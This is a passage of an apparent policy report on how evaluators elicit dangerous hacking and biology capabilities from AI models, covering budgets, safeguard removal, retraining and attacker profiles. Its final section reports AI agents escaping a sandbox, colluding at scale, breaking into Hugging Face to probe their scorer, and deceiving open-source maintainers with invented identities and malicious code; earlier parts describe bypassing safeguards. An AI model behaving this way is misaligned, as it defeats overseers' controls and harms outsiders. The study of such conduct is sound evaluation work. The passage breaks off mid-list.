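McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve over a range of budgets. This takes little more work than reporting a single score at the largest budget, because the evaluator can record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded and calculate the results for every smaller budget from the same runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) does this in dollars for the public Cybench puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with a limit of $2.10. The agents did not know their limits, and might have done somewhat better at $0.80 if they had known to economise.

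A curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the largest budget with the score at half of it:

remaining growth = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, it is still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth below one point weak. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, all ten models were still above that rate at 50 million tokens, so none had reached its limit. On "The Last Ones", two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

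AISI wants to define a "minimum informative budget", large enough that more tokens no longer bring harder tasks within a model's reach. It also hopes to forecast results at large token budgets from results at small ones. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a model would become able to complete. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a developer may care much more about one particular task than about the average.

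Even a flat curve can be misleading, because a different scaffold might have produced further gains, as McFadyen and colleagues warn about their own tests, which used one simple scaffold throughout. To make a release decision, someone must still choose a point on the curve. For an amateur with $1,000, an evaluator can read the result directly from runs that cost that much in total. For a state with $10 million, the curve will usually end far below the attacker's budget, so its last point is only a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve.

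## Retraining the model and removing its safeguards

A bigger token budget, better tools and a file of documents all leave the model itself unchanged. Someone who has the model's files can also change the model. They can stop it refusing, which makes it willing to use abilities it already has, or train it further to make it better at the harmful task, which can add new abilities.

Retraining a model takes skill at elicitation as well as affordances such as training data and processors. A retrained version that someone else has published is only an affordance.

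### What a refusal hides

Most tests score a refusal as zero, just like a wrong answer, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it passed the 20% mark that the company uses for human experts.

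Even rare refusals can spoil a long test. If a model refuses 5% of steps, it will get through a 20-step attack without refusing only 36% of the time, however skilled it is. But an attacker may be able to ask again. AISI found that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or at least turn off its filters. UK AISI and CAISI disabled the filters on closed American models before comparing them with Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with cyber safeguards disabled, both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. It warns that the results don't reflect public use.

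These scores overstate what an attacker who still faces the safeguards can do, by an amount that depends on how well the safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs outside confirmation. If the comparison is right, safeguards do little to limit a moderately persistent attacker using GLM-5.3 but may greatly limit one using Claude.

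### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure how much danger safeguards conceal. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate those capabilities as:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

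Accuracy is the model's score on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions used to estimate its hazardous knowledge. The compliance rate is how often the model answers a separate set of openly dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and hacking.

The researchers tested ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened as models got larger. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so removing equally strong refusals exposes more capability. Suppose a small model answers 35% of questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that removing safeguards raises each model's compliance from 10% to 95%. The small model's effective capability rises by about 30 percentage points and the large model's by 68.

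This measure is only a rough proxy. A model that knows nothing but always complies would score 25%, because that is what random guessing gets on four-option questions. A model might also do well on the quiz and still give useless answers to the dangerous requests, because the formula combines results from two different sets of questions. Dombrowski and colleagues say a direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. They know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk.

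The main finding doesn't depend much on those details. The gap will grow as long as larger models know more and their refusals remain about as easy to remove. In 2025, this made open-weight developers' usual practice look inadequate. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

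Wallace and colleagues went further by trying to improve the model's abilities as well as remove its refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they took a nearly finished version and retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant training data and several million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on practice tasks.

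One version was retrained only to stop refusing requests. It refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. A second version was also trained on biology problems with a web browser. A third was trained on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, with a command line that had standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

The researchers compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3, in a form that did not refuse, and with three open-weight models.

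| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Better than all three |

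The retrained model still did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data specifically to address that weakness. On four other tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. On five cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger model and having the model choose among several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

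Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and using the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tests and the retrained one rarely found anything useful online. The hacking result is therefore clearer evidence about training for ability alone, and it suggests that such training added little to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Retraining did help the much weaker model in the $36 experiment by Wei and colleagues, perhaps because that model had more room to improve.

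### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release, the company asked whether an attacker could train the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models in general. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged that any added risk was small.

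The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models and a determined attacker could. But they acknowledge that if each release is compared only with earlier ones, a series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

Wallace and colleagues also give several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and they cite Singer and colleagues' work as evidence that better ones could help. An attacker might also restore biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They found some evidence that this would not quickly improve the model, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on roughly twice as much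 biological material.

### Who can retrain a model

An attacker's ability to retrain a model or remove its safeguards depends mainly on access to the model's files. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced groups with about as much computing and expertise as an AI developer. An open-weight release gives all four groups access at once. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, therefore recommend assessing an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it.

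The largest models are expensive to run and retrain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users will lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. But one capable team can retrain a model and publish it for others to use. The download page for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month but linked to only three retrained versions. Far more people evidently download such a model than retrain it publicly, though the page doesn't show private retraining.

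Most attackers using a hosted model can only send requests and read the answers. Some developers sell further training as a service, and Tse and colleagues warn that customers can use it to override safeguards. These developers can still monitor the service and close accounts.

Theft removes these limits for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief publishes the files. Zhang (2026) therefore includes protection against theft among the ways to reduce misuse in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Testing the model as customers receive it may be adequate for assessing what an amateur could do with the ordinary service, but it is much less informative about a state that might steal the files.

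### How far open-weight models lag behind

The difference in access matters more because open-weight models are not much weaker than closed ones. In July 2026, AISI compared them on 70 narrow hacking tasks and several cyber ranges. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on the narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

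The upper figure of seven months is less certain because it comes from only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a newer estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, based on GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag has grown.

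A lag measured across a whole set of tasks can hide a larger gap on the most dangerous ones. In their July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws from ExploitBench, all in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved full control, meaning the ability to run any code it chose, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2.

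Because of the lag, tests of closed models with safeguards off also measure an ability that few attackers can use now but that many may be able to get from a downloadable model within several months. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model that matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027. AISI cautions that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability.

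### A small training run and a large one

UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results before the date by which its developer planned to release the model files. They tested the model as its developer supplied it, so their result of zero out of 41 doesn't show what someone could achieve by retraining it. Z.ai's experience suggests that retraining would add more than OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss might imply.

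According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a flaw from a description | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a complete exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
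| ExploitGym: exploits written within two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: exploits written within six hours | 39 | 130 |

Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai was surprised by how quickly this ability developed as it scaled up post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the model's files by two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards.

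The two cases may differ because OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a narrow set of puzzles, while Z.ai also made GLM-5.3 much better at programming and long tasks. Wallace and colleagues found that their model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. Broad training in long tasks might correct these habits where a few hundred puzzles might not. The models also differ in size and age, so the contrast doesn't prove this explanation.

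A state could attempt something closer to Z.ai's effort, and might also have a private collection of software flaws to train on. The training run in OpenAI's study is therefore reasonable evidence about what a criminal group with a few million dollars could do, but weak evidence about an intelligence service with a large technical staff. Tse and colleagues say that simulated attacks of this kind give a tighter upper bound on what attackers could extract from a model. That bound holds only for attackers who can't train the model better than the evaluators did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

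One defence of testing with small training runs is that a state able to carry out a large one may not need the model. It could start from another open-weight model or build its own, so any single release would help it little. This argument holds when the new model is no better than those already available, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss in biology. It is weaker when the new model is the strongest available, because the state could then start its training from a more capable model.

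As with token budgets, developers can learn more from a small training run by checking whether the score is still rising at the end. Even if it has levelled off, different training data could raise it. Developers also know how much their own recent post-training has added. Two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, the same base model scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench, so a safety margin of a few points, which might have seemed generous at release, would have been too small.

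## How evaluators choose what to supply

Before a test starts, evaluators must decide how many tools, documents, tokens and attempts the model will get, and how much retraining and human help. They generally follow one of two rules. In an attacker-matched test, they give the model only what a specified attacker could supply. In a maximal-affordance test, they give it everything they can supply themselves, to find the upper limit of its ability.

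### What each rule can show

An attacker-matched test directly estimates how well a model would perform in the attacker's environment. If a criminal group has $50,000 and a week, and the model succeeds in 30% of runs with those resources, the group's chance of succeeding at that task is probably near 30%, provided it is about as good at elicitation as the evaluators. The hard part is finding out what resources such groups have. Evaluators also have to run a separate test for each kind of attacker and start again when a better scaffold leaks.

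A maximal test gives the model every available resource, so evaluators don't have to describe a particular attacker. It is most informative when the model fails, because a model that can't do a task with every resource probably can't do it with fewer, unless irrelevant tools got in the way. One failed test can therefore cover many attackers. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs, evaluators need 59 failures in a row. Covering five kinds of attacker would take 295 runs if each had its own matched test, but 59 with a single maximal test.

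The main objection to maximal testing is that when a model succeeds, the evaluators still don't know who else could get the same result. A model that needs a custom toolkit, $100,000 of tokens and a specialist's advice may be no help to an amateur. Each run is also expensive, a live internet connection can endanger outsiders, and a developer that retrains a model for attacks then has to protect it from theft.

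Even in a "maximal" test, evaluators can supply only the resources they have. Matching a well-funded intelligence service would require supplying more, and probably nobody outside a government could run such a test.

Evaluators can combine the rules by running the maximal test first. If the model fails, the result also applies to every attacker with fewer resources. If it succeeds, they can remove resources until what remains matches a particular attacker's resources, and see whether the model still succeeds. AISI aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and also uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different technical skill, subject expertise and computing power.

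### What the companies have written down

Most leading developers publish a policy on how they manage severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, compares these policies and lists "full capability elicitation" as an element they share. A company that commits to this intends to avoid underestimating its models when it tests them. Companies mostly refer to attackers when they explain how far they will go, even though the commitment sounds like the maximal rule.

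Zhang collected the wording from twelve companies' policies as of April 2026. OpenAI aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted for the access those actors would have. That standard calls for retraining an open-weight model, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, but may not call for retraining a hosted one. Microsoft writes that the resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". This seems to allow a small test followed by a forecast, although Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a model could complete with a larger token budget. Meta revised its framework in April 2026 and wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", accounting for their money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratories.

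To apply any of these rules, a tester has to know who the attackers are. The table combines Zhang's survey with the newer text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Developer and date of policy | Attackers seeking weapons | Hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | None described |
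| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant background; experts; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | People with a STEM education; experts with PhDs | From low-skilled people to well-resourced experts |
| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None described directly, but expert teams that need a month or more serve as a yardstick |

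Of the five, only Anthropic says how much money its attackers have, and "millions of dollars" is a wide range. None says how much time its attackers have. A tester can't turn "well-resourced" into a token budget, and Zhang notes that such labels leave it unclear whether five attempts or 100 would better represent an attacker. Magic, a much smaller AI company, was more specific in 2024, describing one of its attackers as a talented computer science undergraduate "spending 3 months and $1m in compute". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

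### From a fixed amount to a judgement

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The 2023 version set elicitation at 1% of training compute and required a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. A fixed share is easy to check but doesn't depend on how much attackers can spend. If a training run cost $100 million, the rule would imply about $1 million of elicitation, whether the concern was an amateur with $1,000 or a state with $1 billion.

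In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both figures with a requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that specific methods may go out of date. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". They therefore had to account for publicly available scaffolds, but not necessarily for an intrusion company's private ones.

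Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version has no rule on tools, fine-tuning or elicitation effort. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to describe its evaluations in a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it can't yet specify in advance, in highly specific terms, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also addresses the subject in a separate compliance framework under California's AI safety law, SB 53.

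This flexibility lets testers adopt better methods without waiting for a new policy, but it also makes lapses harder to see. Anthropic (2026) lists the ways the company fell short of its first policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It could recognise the lapse because it had a written standard for the tests. An outsider would struggle to tell from the current policy whether a similar omission broke any commitment. But strict rules had drawbacks too. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed elicitation, so it extended the interval to six months.

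### Europe's double requirement

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is more demanding. It requires signatories to assess severe risks throughout a model's life, and its clause on elicitation combines the two rules. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, signatories must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the way people will use the model. The Institute's examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompts, rate limits and the amount of computing the model may use while it works.

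The two requirements diverge when attackers are very weak or very strong. State-of-the-art elicitation goes well beyond what a novice could do, so for novices it produces something like a maximal test. For an intelligence service, matching the attacker is more demanding. A cautious developer would meet the more demanding one in each case, but the Institute's summary of the clause gives no figure for money, tokens or time.

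METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would run light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubled and before giving the model new tools. It would repeat the full assessment before any material change in the model's affordances, much as Sharkey and colleagues recommended in 2023.

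One of METR's sample thresholds also shows why the definition of a danger level should specify the model's resources. A model would cross this threshold if it succeeded half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The company would test an "elicited" model, but the threshold doesn't specify a token budget. AISI's similar estimates rose severalfold with a higher token limit, so the choice of budget could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

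### From policy to practice

Outside reviewers have found the companies' commitments weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would score 54%. They also object to phrases like "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. They assessed only what the companies had promised, not what their testers did, and Anthropic and Meta have since revised their policies.

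AISI takes a more practical approach with a checklist for elicitation experiments. Researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, choose the type of analysis in advance, and check that answers haven't leaked from the training data into the test. They then fix obvious failures, confirm that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of plausible ones. They also report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. A researcher who followed this checklist would probably have noticed that DeepSeek V3.2 kept stopping before it called any biology tools. But the checklist is mostly about using resources well, and a researcher could follow it carefully with a budget far below the attacker's.

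### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators often can't choose the most important resources, because the developer decides which version of the model they receive and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it |
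|---|---|---|
| 1. Black-box | Send requests and read answers, sometimes with safety training or filters removed | Basic facts, such as the standing prompt and the deployed model's tools |
| 2. Grey-box | Also retrain the model on their own data and see some of its internal workings | Also the developer's test methods and the settings under which the model runs |
| 3. White-box | Inspect and change its internal workings, and define their own training goals | Also full internal test reports and the design of the scaffold |

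An evaluator at the first level can remove the safeguards, which are an attacker's main obstacle, but can't retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues consider retraining especially valuable for models that other people will be able to modify. An evaluator who can't retrain an open-weight model before its release has fewer affordances than anyone who downloads it afterwards.

What the developer tells evaluators also matters, because an evaluator who doesn't know how the developer's own scaffold works may build a worse one and mistake that scaffold's limits for the model's.

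Evaluators often have very little time. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. An attacker with six months has 26 times as long. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or rerun tests that went wrong. Evaluators who lack time therefore lack other affordances too, particularly a good scaffold.

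Developers restrict access because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or misuse a version of the model that lacks safeguards, and because supervising the work takes up staff time. A long test also delays the release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may test a version quite different from the final product. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risk by keeping the model on their own servers or inviting evaluators to work on site.

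According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the EU Code should give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safety measures. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they make reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and fail.

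### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang's main proposal is a standard way to describe attackers, so that evaluators can derive test conditions from the description. The description covers six attributes, each with five tiers except operational infrastructure, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI | Writes prompts for an existing service | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
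| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organizational capacity | Up to four people who share all the work | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang set the money and time tiers partly from records of real attacks, with costs in 2026 dollars. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. For hackers, Zhang uses the time between a break-in and its discovery. In 2025, about 42% of break-ins were discovered within a week, and about 12% went undiscovered for more than six months.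 These figures leave out the preparation before the break-in, so they understate how long hackers spend on an attack.

A profile combines a tier, or range of tiers, from each attribute, which keeps an evaluator from treating "moderately capable" attackers as interchangeable. Zhang contrasts a radicalised microbiology graduate, who has a university laboratory and several months but under $1,000, with a small criminal gang that has far more money but only a week. The graduate already has the scientific knowledge, so Zhang would use trained biologists as participants and test whether the model helps them with planning. The gang would mostly need the model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

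### A test for a criminal gang

Evaluators can turn the gang's profile into a cyber test. The first two columns follow Zhang, and the third applies the profile to a simulated network.

| Attribute and tier | What the gang has | What the test should supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI skill: advanced | Can build software around a model but doesn't retrain it | A custom scaffold with lasting memory and outside tools; no retraining |
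| Knowledge: aware | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Web search and public flaw reports; no briefing on the target |
| Organisation: group | Five people with an informal leader | Several people who review results and restart stalled runs |
| Infrastructure: dedicated | Commercial attack software and rented servers | Similar software on several machines |
| Money: moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | Tokens, software and servers within a fixed total |
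| Time: expedient | One day to one week | Up to seven days, including preparation |

Suppose the gang has $100,000 and spends $10,000 of it on tokens. At AISI's price of about $85 for a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.6, that buys about 118 runs, compared with the usual ten in an AISI range test. The rest could pay for servers, attack software and stolen passwords. The evaluators could let the participants either find their own way into the network or buy a password from the same budget.

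The documents should reflect what the gang could find for itself. It can read public reports of known flaws, so the test should include them, but not the source code of commercial software or a description of a flaw that nobody has reported. The gang also knows little about its victim, and Zhang expects research on the target to be one of the model's main uses. The fictional company therefore needs material to research, such as a website, staff profiles and job advertisements that mention its software. If the attacker were more expert, evaluators would give the model hints for the steps the attacker could do unaided. Otherwise the model might fail at a step the attacker didn't need help with.

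The seven days include preparation, such as building a scaffold. But participants should get some practice before that period begins because, as Zhang points out, they usually start out unfamiliar with the test environment, whereas criminals already know their own equipment. Participants should also be able to work over several sessions and keep the model's notes from one session to the next.

This test would be more generous than a typical range test in money, attempts and human help, but less generous in its starting position.

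The tiers still leave a lot to judgement. The money tier covers a twentyfold range, so evaluators should probably test both ends of it. Assigning tiers is also difficult. Zhang describes the gang's AI skill as "intermediate" but gives it the next tier up, "advanced". Zhang's profile places the microbiology graduate in the second tier, although the graduate has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest. For the gang, the choice of tier determines whether the test includes a custom scaffold, which can make a large difference.

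The attributes also don't cover which version of the model the attacker can use. Zhang writes mainly about open-weight models, where everyone can get the same files. For a hosted model, evaluators also have to decide whether the attacker faces the developer's filters, has found a way around them or has stolen the model.

### What a report has to disclose

Zhang proposes that companies describe attackers in their policies by all six attributes, and explain in each system card how every test took those attributes into account. An independent body would check both documents and enter the profiles in a public registry before the results were known, much as economists register trials in advance. This would stop a developer from choosing the attacker profile to suit the results. For example, if a model failed with $1,000 of tokens but succeeded with $100,000, the developer couldn't then claim that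 it had only been concerned about amateurs.

A reader also needs to know the conditions of the test.

| What the report should state | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The model version, and which refusals and filters the testers removed | Whether a failure might be a refusal |
| Tools, scaffold, documents and internet access | Which of the attacker's resources the test left out |
| Token and time limits, their cost, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | Whether a richer attacker would probably do better |
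| Number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or counts any success | Whether the result applies to a target that allows retries |
| Any retraining, with the amount of data and computing | How the testers' effort compares with a criminal's or a state's |
| Human help, and how well the helpers do without the model | How much of a success belongs to the model |
| The testers' own skill and hours of work | Whether an attacker might be better at elicitation |
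| The starting position, planted flaws and any defenders | How much the target itself affected the result |

This information would let a reader see that the gang could afford over ten times as many runs as a typical test includes, which would not be clear from a statement that the model failed ten times.

Most of these items are amounts or general descriptions, so publishing them would help attackers very little. Prompts, pathogen details and safeguard weaknesses are more dangerous to release. Zhang would remove such material from the public registry. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers share full reports with outside evaluators with strong security.

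Under its current policy, Anthropic discloses every redaction in a Risk Report, at least in general terms. But it guarantees a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. For less capable models, its oversight trust decides whether to request a review. Anthropic could therefore publish a redacted account of a weapons test without any outsider checking the missing parts.

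Some developers simply tell outside evaluators that their findings do not contradict the developer's internal results, as OpenAI told METR. That is useful evidence that neither test was a fluke, but two tests with the same small budget could easily agree and both miss what a better-funded attacker would find.

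## When a realistic test endangers outsiders

A test that gives a model an attacker's resources can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. This happened twice in July 2026. In OpenAI's tests, AI agents broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents in AISI's range tests misused internet access that AISI had deliberately given them.

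### The escape at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its model GPT-5.6 Sol and on a highly capable research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so it relied on isolation to prevent damage. The agents had no direct internet connection and got software from an internal server that supplied copies of public packages.

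This arrangement is meant to give a model tools without internet access. It failed because the server had a route to the outside, and agents found previously unknown flaws that let them use that route. OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first got out through the server in May, during training. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the run need not be stopped. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and blocked the flaws it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

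Between 10 and 13 July, agents found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online. They used these credentials and flaws in the company's systems to gain administrator-level control of part of those systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion.

According to OpenAI, the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the flaws they had to use. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags that prove success, but they assumed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI apparently had no such check. METR concluded that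 the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. Some agents thus gained a live connection and hundreds of collaborators, neither of which OpenAI had supplied.

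METR's three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The transcripts are good evidence of the agents' motives, but the investigators had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to do much of the transcript reading.

### Granted access at AISI

In ten of the 122 runs, AISI's agents used their internet connection to take a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. The agents stayed inside their virtual machines throughout and did not try to attack AISI's own systems.

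Seventeen of those actions came from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the model's 43, or 21%. The tenth affected run was one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the five other models had none in 44 runs. At a rate of 21%, a test with the usual ten runs would have about a 90% chance of at least one incident. That estimate assumes the runs are independent. These were not entirely independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public.

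In the most serious case, an agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It proposed a change containing malicious code, invented people to vouch for it, and messaged the project's maintainers under false names. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

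AISI lists four contributing causes:

- The agents were persistent. They kept looking for a way to complete the task, and some of the ways they found involved deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible without going out of bounds. This is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.
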